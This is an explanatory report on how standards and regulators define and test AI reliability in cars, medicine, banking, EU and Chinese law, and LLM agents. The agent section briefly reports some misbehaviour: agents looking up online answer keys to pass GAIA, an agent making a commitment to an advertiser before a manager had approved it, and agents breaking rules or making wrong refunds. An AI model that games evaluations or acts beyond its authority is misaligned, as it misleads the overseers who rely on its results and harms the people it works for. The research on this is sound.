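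A narrow operational design domain (ODD) reduces the variety of data a developer needs, but the car must detect when it is about to leave that domain and then stop safely or hand over to a driver. Fog is harder to predict than dusk, and a camera system that fails to recognize it may keep reporting an empty road.

ISO 26262, the older standard for vehicle electronics, deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a pedestrian detector can miss someone in dark clothing even when every part is working. ISO 21448, from 2022, covers such hazards, which arise from the limits of the design or from foreseeable misuse. Developers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then try to reduce the number of hazardous ones, both known and unknown. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies ISO 21448 and AMLAS to simulated automatic braking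 for pedestrians, describes both as high-level guidance whose details engineers must work out for each case.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the two ISO standards to machine learning. It requires safety requirements for the model, a managed life cycle for the data sets, and an argument that the remaining errors are acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a vehicle without a human driver. It lists many topics the case must address, from maintenance to passenger behaviour, and requires the company to keep checking the case against experience on the road. It sets no maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow it and accept different levels of risk.

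A United Nations forum sets vehicle regulations that are binding in many countries. Its Regulation 157 allows a car to keep its lane without supervision on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and separate the two directions of traffic. A later amendment raised the speed limit for such systems from 60 to 130 km/h. The system must avoid the crashes that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have an approved process for managing software updates. The forum has also been preparing a wider regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the company and monitoring in use. The United States doesn't apply these regulations, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles.

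### What 479 disengagements show

Since road rules rely so much on experience in use, it matters how companies count their failures. For the Californian disengagements, or exits from autonomous mode, Pan and colleagues modelled the number expected in a month as

expected disengagements = miles driven × exp(α + βt),

where t is the month, α sets the company's starting rate and β its trend. If β is negative, disengagements per mile are falling.

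| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | Trend, in standard errors from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | 1.3 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | 6.0 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | 3.5 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | 0.3 |

Waymo had the fewest disengagements per mile of the four companies, although it had the most in total. Its cars drove about 2.7 million miles in the two years. Pony AI had the fewest disengagements in total, but its cars drove only about 190,000 miles.

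Waymo's rate fell by an estimated 2.1% a month, which would amount to a drop of about 40% over two years. Whether this decline is real depends on how much the monthly counts vary by chance. The simplest model, the Poisson distribution, assumes that events occur independently at a steady rate, so the variance of a count equals its mean. Under this assumption, Waymo's estimated trend (β = −0.021) has a standard error of 0.011. This puts it 1.9 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

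The actual counts scattered about twice as much as the Poisson model allows. Pan and colleagues estimate the excess by comparing each month's count with its expected value:

φ = Σ [(observed − expected)² / expected] / degrees of freedom.

For Waymo, φ is 2.03. Multiplying the standard error by √φ gives 0.011 × √2.03 = 0.016, which puts the trend only 1.3 standard errors from zero. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 5% a month to a rise of about 1%. Waymo may well have improved, but these records are not enough to establish it. The trends at Cruise and Pony AI remain distinguishable from zero after the same correction.

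The correction widens the interval but does not explain the scatter, which could come from a month on harder routes or with new cars in the fleet. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger because they depend partly on the human in the test car. A company could lower its rate by telling its staff to intervene later, and running a red light does not count as a disengagement if nobody intervenes.

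### Crashes with nobody at the wheel

Crashes in driverless service are closer to what the public cares about. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian.

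The human figures come from police reports and mileage estimates for ordinary streets in the areas where Waymo operates, because a national average would include freeways and country roads that the cars didn't serve. The researchers also raised the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police. Critics can fairly question this adjustment because it rests on national estimates, while Waymo has to report its own crashes to the federal regulator in detail. Serious injuries seldom go unreported, so the 85% figure depends less on the adjustment, but it is uncertain because there were few such crashes.

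Another objection is that the people who made the comparison work for the company, although the federal crash reports are public and outsiders can repeat much of the analysis. The human group also includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking. An average of all drivers is the right comparison for estimating how many injuries the fleet prevents, but a sober driver in a new car would be a harder standard. The fleet drove mostly in cities with mild weather, so the results are little evidence of how it would perform in snow. It has also driven too few miles to show whether it causes fewer deaths. At the rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over that distance, so a record of zero would not show that the fleet is safer.

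These objections don't easily explain such a large gap in injuries, so it is still good evidence that the cars injured fewer people than average drivers did on those streets. But the whole fleet could share a particular fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. The fleet had this fault despite its low overall crash rate, so a requirement about school buses would have needed its own test.

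### Tolerated failure, permitted conditions and updates

| | Aviation | Road transport |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated failure | A limit per flight hour for each class of severity | Usually a comparison with a human driver, or a target in the company's safety case |
| Permitted conditions | Conditions stated in the approved design; learned components only in less critical functions | The ODD, which can include city streets with no driver |
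| Updates | A fixed model; changes require a fresh look at the evidence they affect | Frequent updates, under an approved process where UN rules apply |

Aviation's limits are much stricter than road transport's, and so far they have kept learned components out of functions where an error could destroy an aircraft. Road transport has let learned components control the whole vehicle and relies more on evidence from use. This is partly because a car, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop when its system's confidence is low. Human drivers also crash often enough that a fleet's improvement over them can be measured within a few years, although other road users bear the risk while that evidence accumulates.

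Both the FAA and EASA start with models that stop learning before installation. Under EASA's guidance, even changing the computer that runs the model calls for an analysis of which evidence still holds. A car company that updates its software every few weeks learns faster and can repair a fault in the whole fleet at once. But its 56.7 million miles were driven by a long series of software versions, and the current version has driven only some of them. To count the rest as evidence for the current version, the company has to show that no update made the car worse in a way the average would hide.

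## What do medicine, finance and general AI law require?

A model's results at one hospital can be weak evidence of how it will perform at another, just as miles driven by an old software version are weak evidence about a new one. Medical researchers therefore use external validation, which means testing a model on data from a site, time or population not used to build it. They insist on it because of two well-known failures.

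### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals were using it by the time *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The Michigan researchers measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported.

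The sepsis alarm went off for 6,971 patients (18%), of whom only 843 (12%) had sepsis. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Of the 843 it caught, all but 183 were already receiving prompt antibiotics, so there were 38 alerts for each patient the alarm might have helped.

Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the public health authorities and discarded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh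 doesn't accuse Epic of a mistake in its analysis, since the two groups measured different things. A required AUC therefore means little without a case definition and a minimum warning time.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external validations of the Epic sepsis model with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. In a comparison of nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

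Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
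|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. For the cases it caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted, depending on the site. But if Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the new version would have caught far fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases.

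Michigan's 60% catch rate also overstates how well the model works. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if a patient's blood count isn't back yet, so the researchers left out patients who already had sepsis by then. The model gives no usable warning for those patients, and counting them as missed lowers the catch rate to 42%.

### COVID-19 models that recognised children

In 2020 researchers published hundreds of models for diagnosing COVID-19, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts and co-authors reviewed them and found none fit for clinical use. MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021) gives the number of tools as 415, but that counts the papers left after a first screening. Only 62 of those passed a further quality check and received a full review. Later papers, including *Flawed Datasets of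 Monkeypox Skin Images*, cite the figure of 62.

Derek Driggs, one of the reviewers, described to MIT Technology Review how problems in the data had affected the models. Some teams had merged public collections that contained the same scans, so they tested their models on images from the training set. Many used scans of children as their examples of patients without COVID-19, and their models learned to recognise children. Driggs's own group trained a model that predicted severe illness from whether the patient was lying down, because the sickest patients had been scanned that way. Other models picked up on the font that particular hospitals used to label their scans.

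The labels were also a weakness, because many collections counted a scan as COVID-19 based on a radiologist's reading, without a confirming laboratory test.

New papers kept reusing the same poor data. *Flawed Datasets of Monkeypox Skin Images* describes a separate review in which only nine of more than a hundred COVID-19 X-ray datasets met the criteria for a proper assessment of bias. Over 200 published articles relied on the most popular datasets, which were not among the nine.

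The verdict of "none" may be slightly too harsh. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19* reviews 463 publications from 2020 and also finds that the vast majority were flawed, but it identifies 12 that met substantially higher standards. Good research practice still doesn't make a model ready for patients. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* retested published models, including many that Roberts and co-authors had reviewed, on data from several hospitals. The results contradicted the original reports, many of which had given AUCs above 0.90.

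### Approved devices in ordinary hospitals

Products that have passed a regulator's checks do better than research prototypes. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026) tested software that carries the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. They ran it at the manufacturer's default threshold on X-rays of 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria, and checked the results against CT scans. The software detected 91% of fractures, 84% of cases of fluid around the lungs, 77% of nodules and masses, and 64% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung collapses.

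These rates cover only abnormalities that radiologists could see on the X-ray once they knew about them from the CT scan. That is a fair test of X-ray software, but it overstates how much disease the software would find. The patients were also unusual because a doctor had ordered a CT scan for each of them. Pneumothorax, or air trapped around the lung, was present in 2.2% of them. With a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%, about half the software's pneumothorax flags were correct. If one in 500 routine X-rays showed the condition, about 8% of the flags would be correct at the same rates.

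Basar and colleagues also compared the four hospitals, but they treat the comparison as exploratory because there were only 21 cases of pneumothorax and 32 of fracture in total. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* (2025), a meta-analysis of 45 studies of software that detects bleeding in the skull, provides better evidence of a general loss in performance. Sensitivity was 7.0% to 8.1% lower in clinical use than on benchmarks, for both research and commercial systems. This loss is much smaller than that of the COVID-19 models, but it still means more missed bleeds.

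### What the FDA asks of manufacturers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, and explains what it expects in nonbinding guidance documents. In a broad draft on AI devices published in January 2025, it asks for training and test data that represent the device's intended patients, separate results for subgroups such as age, sex and ethnicity, and a plan for monitoring performance after release. Its guidance on updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final, and the current version appeared in August of that year.

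Every update weakens the earlier evidence, so manufacturers can describe certain future changes in a change control plan, which they submit with the original application. The FDA approves these changes together with the device. Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and an assessment of their effects. Manufacturers can then make each covered change without a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

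Suppose the maker of a sepsis alarm plans to retrain it every year. The plan might keep the inputs and intended patients the same, require each new version to catch at least 90 of 100 newly collected sepsis cases, and assess whether retraining could make the alarm worse for any group. The maker can retrain the alarm each year within those limits without a new application, but needs one to extend the alarm from adults to children because the plan doesn't cover that change.

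A loosely written plan can let a manufacturer retest until an inadequate version passes by chance. If the passing mark is 90 out of 100 cases, a version that actually catches 88% of cases has about a one in three chance of passing. If the manufacturer retrains and tests five such versions, each on a fresh sample, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger test.

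FDA clearance is limited evidence that an AI device benefits patients. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI for heart scans, reports that 97.1% of the devices it counted took this route and that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2%. A hospital still has to check how a cleared device performs on its own patients, as Wong and colleagues recommend for the sepsis model.

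### Model risk in banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan, which card payments to block and how much money to hold against losses. From 2011, American regulators' main guidance on such models was a letter known as SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The new guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from a model, including bad decisions based on its output. Even an accurate model can carry high risk if someone uses it for the wrong purpose.

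Three of the controls in the guidance bear directly on reliability. The first is independent validation. People with the right expertise, enough independence to be objective and enough standing to get changes made should examine the model's design, data and results, normally before anyone uses it. If a bank needs to use the model sooner, it should limit that use or monitor the model more closely until validation is complete. The same principles apply to models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier won't reveal its code or data.

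Another control is outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened. Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, and 260 of them default instead of 200. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation would be 14, and an excess of 60 would almost never happen by chance. But borrowers tend to lose their jobs together in a recession, so the excess may reflect one bad year. The bank has to judge whether to adjust the model's output, recalibrate the model or build a new one. The guidance lets the bank decide how large a deviation to tolerate.

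Banks should understand a model's limits and use it only within them. A model built from car loans to existing customers might perform poorly on new customers who apply online, so a bank would need to analyze it again before using it for them.

Credit models need close attention because the relation between an applicant's data and the risk of default keeps changing. The same income and debts carry more risk when unemployment or interest rates rise, a change known as concept shift. The labels can also arrive a year or more after the loan, and a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid. If the model wrongly rejects a group of reliable borrowers, retraining it on the bank's own loans won't correct the error. Lending to a small random sample of rejected applicants would reveal the error but cause some extra defaults.

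Fraud models have to detect criminals who change their methods when the bank starts blocking them, so last year's fraud is only a partial guide to this year's. A fraudulent payment is also recorded as legitimate until the cardholder disputes it, perhaps weeks later. When the bank blocks a payment, it may never find out whether the payment was fraudulent.

The agencies state that they won't criticise a bank for failing to follow SR 26-2, but they can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for those systems.

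### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a general law with binding duties. Its strictest rules apply to high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The high-risk category also includes credit scoring of individuals but excludes financial fraud detection. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

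| Paragraph | Requirement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system achieves an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and performs consistently throughout its life | Which level is appropriate |
| 2 | The European Commission encourages the development of benchmarks and measurement methods | Which methods providers should use |
| 3 | The instructions for use state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind it | Which metrics to choose, and which data to test on |
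| 4 | The system is as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies; if it keeps learning in use, the provider limits the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs | How large a disturbance it must withstand |
| 5 | The system resists attempts to alter its use, outputs or performance, including corrupted training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes | How capable an attacker to assume |

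Paragraph 3 is the most concrete, but a company could still meet its wording with a figure as uninformative as Plant A's 97% accuracy. Paragraph 4 partly addresses the banks' problem with rejected applicants, because a credit model that keeps learning only from loans it approved is learning from data selected by its own decisions.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to supply the missing detail. If a provider follows a harmonised standard, meaning one listed by the Commission in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The set of standards is incomplete. The one on quality management, which supports Article 17, came out in July, according to BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026). The one on risk management was still a draft in the autumn, and DIN's *AI Risk Management*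 (2026) lists a public comment period that ended on November 11. For Article 15, the standards bodies planned one document on accuracy and robustness and another on cybersecurity.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27, as the law firm Cooley notes. CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* gives the new dates: December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and August 2, 2028 for those built into products. At the end of 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 15 yet.

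The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, justified the delay by saying it would give companies more legal certainty and make the rules more uniform across the Union. The argument has some merit, since companies would otherwise have had to prove an "appropriate" level of accuracy without agreed methods of measuring it. But the delay also gives providers more than another year to sell high-risk systems that don't meet the requirement. Many of those systems won't have to meet it afterwards either, because the Act mostly exempts systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly.

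### China's risk-management standard

China's YD/T 7173-2026 has been in force since November 1, 2026. In *推动AI强化安全治理能力，行业标准明确可问责性等八大维度*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, Song (2026) describes it as the country's first AI risk-management standard aimed at industry. A government-backed research academy wrote it with 22 universities, institutes and companies, and the industry ministry approved it in July. The "/T" in its number means it is a recommended standard, so companies have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

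The standard covers organisations that develop or use AI. They use a checklist to identify risks, then analyse them and grade each one as low, medium, high or severe according to its impact. A small financial loss or slight damage to an organisation's reputation is low risk, while a shutdown of its key business or a leak of critical data is severe. Organisations must also be able to control risks in eight areas: reliability, controllability, security, fairness, transparency, explainability, privacy and accountability.

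The standard uses "reliability" in an unusual sense. According to Song, it calls for value alignment, meaning measures that reduce harmful or inappropriate output and keep results consistent with the system's goals and with ethical norms. A medical chatbot could do well at reducing such output by refusing every dangerous request, yet an engineer would still call it unreliable if it gave the wrong dose of a common drug one time in 20.

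The EU and Chinese approaches differ in who decides how serious a risk is. The AI Act lists high-risk uses in advance, so a company can't take its credit scoring off the list by arguing that errors cost it little. Under the Chinese standard, the organisation grades its own risks, and Song's examples all concern damage to organisations. A bank that wrongly refuses a loan may lose almost nothing, but the refusal can change the applicant's life, and a grade based on the bank's losses would miss that. However, the Chinese standard already applies to the companies that adopt it, and its ready-made checklists and report forms give small companies a starting point. The reliability provisions in both texts set no maximum error rate.

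### Can a law set an error rate?

One defence of this vagueness is that no single minimum accuracy would suit exam marking, credit scoring and border checks, where errors do different amounts of harm and people are not equally able to correct them. A single minimum wouldn't even suit one product in one country. When the sepsis model was set to catch 60% of cases at each of four health systems, between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct, so a legal minimum of 15% would have allowed it at three of them and banned it at Michigan.

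Some rules for a single sector are specific. Aviation rules, for example, limit failures per flight hour. In medicine, the FDA's regulation for certain continuous glucose monitors sets an accuracy requirement for readings below 70 milligrams per decilitre, where a mistake can be dangerous. At least 85% of those readings must be within 15 milligrams per decilitre of a reference blood test. The manufacturer must also test enough readings for the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed 85%, so that a chance result on a small sample isn't sufficient.

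That regulation works because everyone accepts the result of a blood test as the correct answer. Sepsis has no such reference, and the same model's AUC fell from about 0.8 to 0.63 partly because the definition of sepsis changed. If a numerical limit were adopted before doctors agreed on the definition, it would favor whichever company chose the easiest one. Sector rules also use numbers less often than the reply suggests. The Federal Reserve leaves performance thresholds to each bank, and *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* finds that medical AI frameworks agree on principles but not on how much evidence is enough.

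The objection is therefore right about a universal number, but it is no excuse for having none. A general law can require each provider to state a limit, justify it by the harm an error would do, and test it where the system will run. Sector regulators can then fix the value wherever a trusted reference exists. Until they do, a hospital can write its own requirement for a sepsis alarm, here with invented limits:

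> For adult patients at this hospital, the alarm shall catch at least 50% of sepsis cases, as defined by the Sepsis-3 criteria, before a clinician orders antibiotics. At least 15% of alerts shall be correct. The hospital shall set the alarm threshold using its own records and shall count patients without a usable score as missed. It shall repeat the test after every update and report results for emergency and ward patients separately.

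The Sepsis-3 criteria are based on signs of organ damage around the time of a suspected infection, so the hospital can apply them without relying on billing codes. The hospital needs about 380 sepsis cases to measure the catch rate to within 5 percentage points. MetroHealth, where only 2.2% of visits involve sepsis, sees that many in about nine weeks.

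## What should be required of general-purpose models and agents?

A hospital can write a testable requirement for a sepsis alarm because the alarm performs one task, with known inputs, for a defined group of patients. A general-purpose language model accepts almost any request in ordinary language, and an agent built on one can also browse the web, change a database or send an email. Developers can't list in advance all the requests, documents and tools these systems will have to handle, so they can't say what share of them a test covers.

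Rabanser and colleagues explain why the classical definition of reliability is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent. The definition requires agreement on what counts as a failure, but an agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route. It requires a known mix of demands, but users can ask an agent for anything. It also requires stated conditions, which change whenever a website, a tool or the users' habits change. An agent therefore has no natural operating envelope, and the buyer has to create one by limiting its requests, tools and permissions. For example, an airline can test an agent that may only look up, change and refund bookings under a written policy, although it can't test a model on everything people might ask.

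### The same task, a different result

The inspection model at Plant A always gives the same answer for the same photograph. An agent's answer to the same input may vary, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Even with the temperature, which controls this randomness, set to zero, small differences in how busy servers do the arithmetic can change a word, and one changed word can lead the agent to take different steps in the rest of a long task.

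Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request on three attempts out of five and refuses it on the other two. Customers with identical requests get different answers, which can damage the airline's reputation and expose it to legal claims. Average accuracy doesn't reveal this problem, because an agent with an independent 90% chance of success on every attempt at any task would have the same average as one that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

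| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a single run | 90% | 90% |
| Tasks solved at least once in eight runs | almost 100% | 90% |
| Tasks solved in all eight runs | 0.9⁸ = 43% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 | 1 |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent therefore scores 1 on all ten tasks, including the one it never solves. An agent that failed at everything would also score 1, so agents should be required to succeed as well as to be consistent.

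The steady agent is easier to use safely, because the company can find the task it fails by testing and give that task to a person, but if someone can check each result with little effort and try again, the erratic agent is better.

Consistency estimates also depend on the number of runs. With five runs per task, the erratic agent would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, because all five runs would succeed by luck on 59% of tasks.

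### Twelve measures in four dimensions

Outcome consistency is one of twelve measures in Rabanser and colleagues' study. They took the study's four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to limit dangerous failures. Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Dimension | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)² |
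| | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often each type of action occurs |
| | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that differ between two runs' sequences |
| | Resources | exp(−v), where v is the average of standard deviation / mean for quantities such as cost and time |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| | Changed environment | The same ratio with renamed fields and new data formats |
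| | Rewording | The same ratio with paraphrased instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − calibration error |
| | Discrimination | Chance that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure (AUC) |
| | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
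| | Harm | 1 − average severity in tasks where it breaks one (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

Rabanser and colleagues compute an overall reliability score by averaging the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, using the Brier score for predictability. They score safety as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that did severe harm in one task out of 100 would still score 0.99 on safety, so they leave safety out of the overall average and treat it as a separate constraint.

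They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The tasks were 165 GAIA questions, which require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code, and the 26 tau-bench airline tasks with verified answer keys. Each agent ran every task five times. It also ran five paraphrases of each task, written with the typos and abbreviations of real users, and repeated the tasks with a 20% chance of a fault, such as a timeout, on each tool call. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and a separate language model then searched the record for broken rules.

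### Steady tools, unsteady wording

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87.

The two ranges are not quite comparable. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and measures how much of its own accuracy an agent keeps, so even the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.92 on it. Robustness therefore had little room to rise, and the individual dimensions are better evidence than the overall score.

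Agents are still inconsistent. The most accurate agent has an outcome consistency of 0.85. With five runs, a task scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four and 0.04 if the runs split three to two, so 0.85 means roughly 16% to 23% of tasks had mixed results. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task.

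Most agents kept nearly all their accuracy when tools failed or data formats changed. Rewording requests did more damage, with robustness scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Oddly, an agent can work around a server error yet fail because a customer wrote "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

However, the fault test was milder than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the published pseudocode, the testing software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) return an error to the agent.

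Agents handle faults less well in harder tests. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. On average, 79.9% of a model's failures involved not recovering from a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful search. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), the five strongest models solved 92.9% of ordinary tasks but only 46.3% after the researchers added hazards to them. The good results for fault handling therefore probably hold only for brief, simple faults.

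On predictability, newer models are better calibrated, especially Claude models. Discrimination, the ability to separate correct from incorrect answers by confidence, improved on tau-bench but not on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard has an AUC of 0.54, barely better than guessing, so a user who checked only its least confident answers would catch few more errors than one who checked answers at random. On safety, newer models break fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remain the most common violation.

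Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They used a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark, relied on a language model to judge safety, and made subjective choices about which measures to include. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The study excludes deliberate attacks.

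The final version corrects two problems. Four readers noticed that the original formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task with mixed results. The researchers also found agents going straight to online copies of the GAIA answers, and blocked the sites.

### What newer agents can do, and how often

In late November 2026, the newest models on the dashboard were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models have since come out, and other researchers have run some of them repeatedly on the same tasks.

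*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala et al., 2026) tests agents over a working day in a simulated organisation, where other language models play their colleagues. The 100 tasks are technically easy but require the agent to know what it may decide, promise or share. In one, a television programming director has to reschedule a show after a network broadcast displaces it. GPT-6.2 Astra did everything right in one of three runs. In the other two, it offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had approved it.

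| Test | Agent | Success on one run | Success on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work, 3 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 50.0% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Business tasks, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same accuracy on a single run, but GPT-6 Astra is far more consistent across runs, which a buyer comparing only accuracy would miss.

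In the office tests, GPT-6.2 Astra solved 84.0% of tasks at least once in three runs. If it had the same 68.2% chance on every task, it would have solved 97% at least once and 32% every time. If it always solved or always failed a given task, both figures would be 68.2%. Its actual results lie between these two cases, so its performance was consistent on some tasks and varied between runs on others. The success rates are not estimates for ordinary office work, because the researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed.

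Coding tests show the same trade-off between solving more tasks and solving them consistently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus 5.5. A programmer who can run and test several attempts should prefer Opus 5.5, while one who needs a single attempt to be right should prefer GPT-6 Astra. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) also finds uneven reliability on elementary prompts that need a single reply, so the problem is not confined to long tasks.

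Inconsistency doesn't explain every failure, so running an agent again won't always help. For all 13 models that made four attempts, adding hazards to the tests caused more tasks to fail every time than to fail only some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93% of the ordinary tasks with one attempt, but only 44% of the hazardous ones with four.

### Is reliability just capability?

A perfect agent would always succeed and could always be fully confident, so a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. On this view, separate reliability measures are redundant, and developers need only make agents more capable.

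Rabanser and colleagues reply that the argument holds only at perfect accuracy, and that harder benchmarks will keep agents below that level for the foreseeable future. Below perfect accuracy, agents with the same accuracy can differ in ways that matter to a user, as the steady and erratic agents do.

The evidence is mixed on how far capability brings reliability. The six most accurate agents on the dashboard also have the six highest overall reliability scores, so capability helps. In the office tests, success on a single run closely followed a general index of model capability, with a correlation of 0.93 over nine models. But for checks on whether an agent kept information confidential, the correlation over 15 models was only 0.30. The strongest agents failed 31.4% of these checks and the weakest 48.2%, but the index was still a poor guide to how well a given model would do. The confidentiality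 result rests on 36 checks, and human reviewers and the automated judge agreed less on these than on any others.

More thinking time also reduced failures to do what was required by 30%, but it reduced forbidden actions by only 10%. Measuring capability therefore can't replace a test of restraint or decide between two agents with similar accuracy.

Some users don't want every kind of reliability. A person looking for ideas may prefer an agent that gives a different list each time. Rabanser and colleagues accept that such a user should leave consistency out of the score.

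### Four places where an agent can fail

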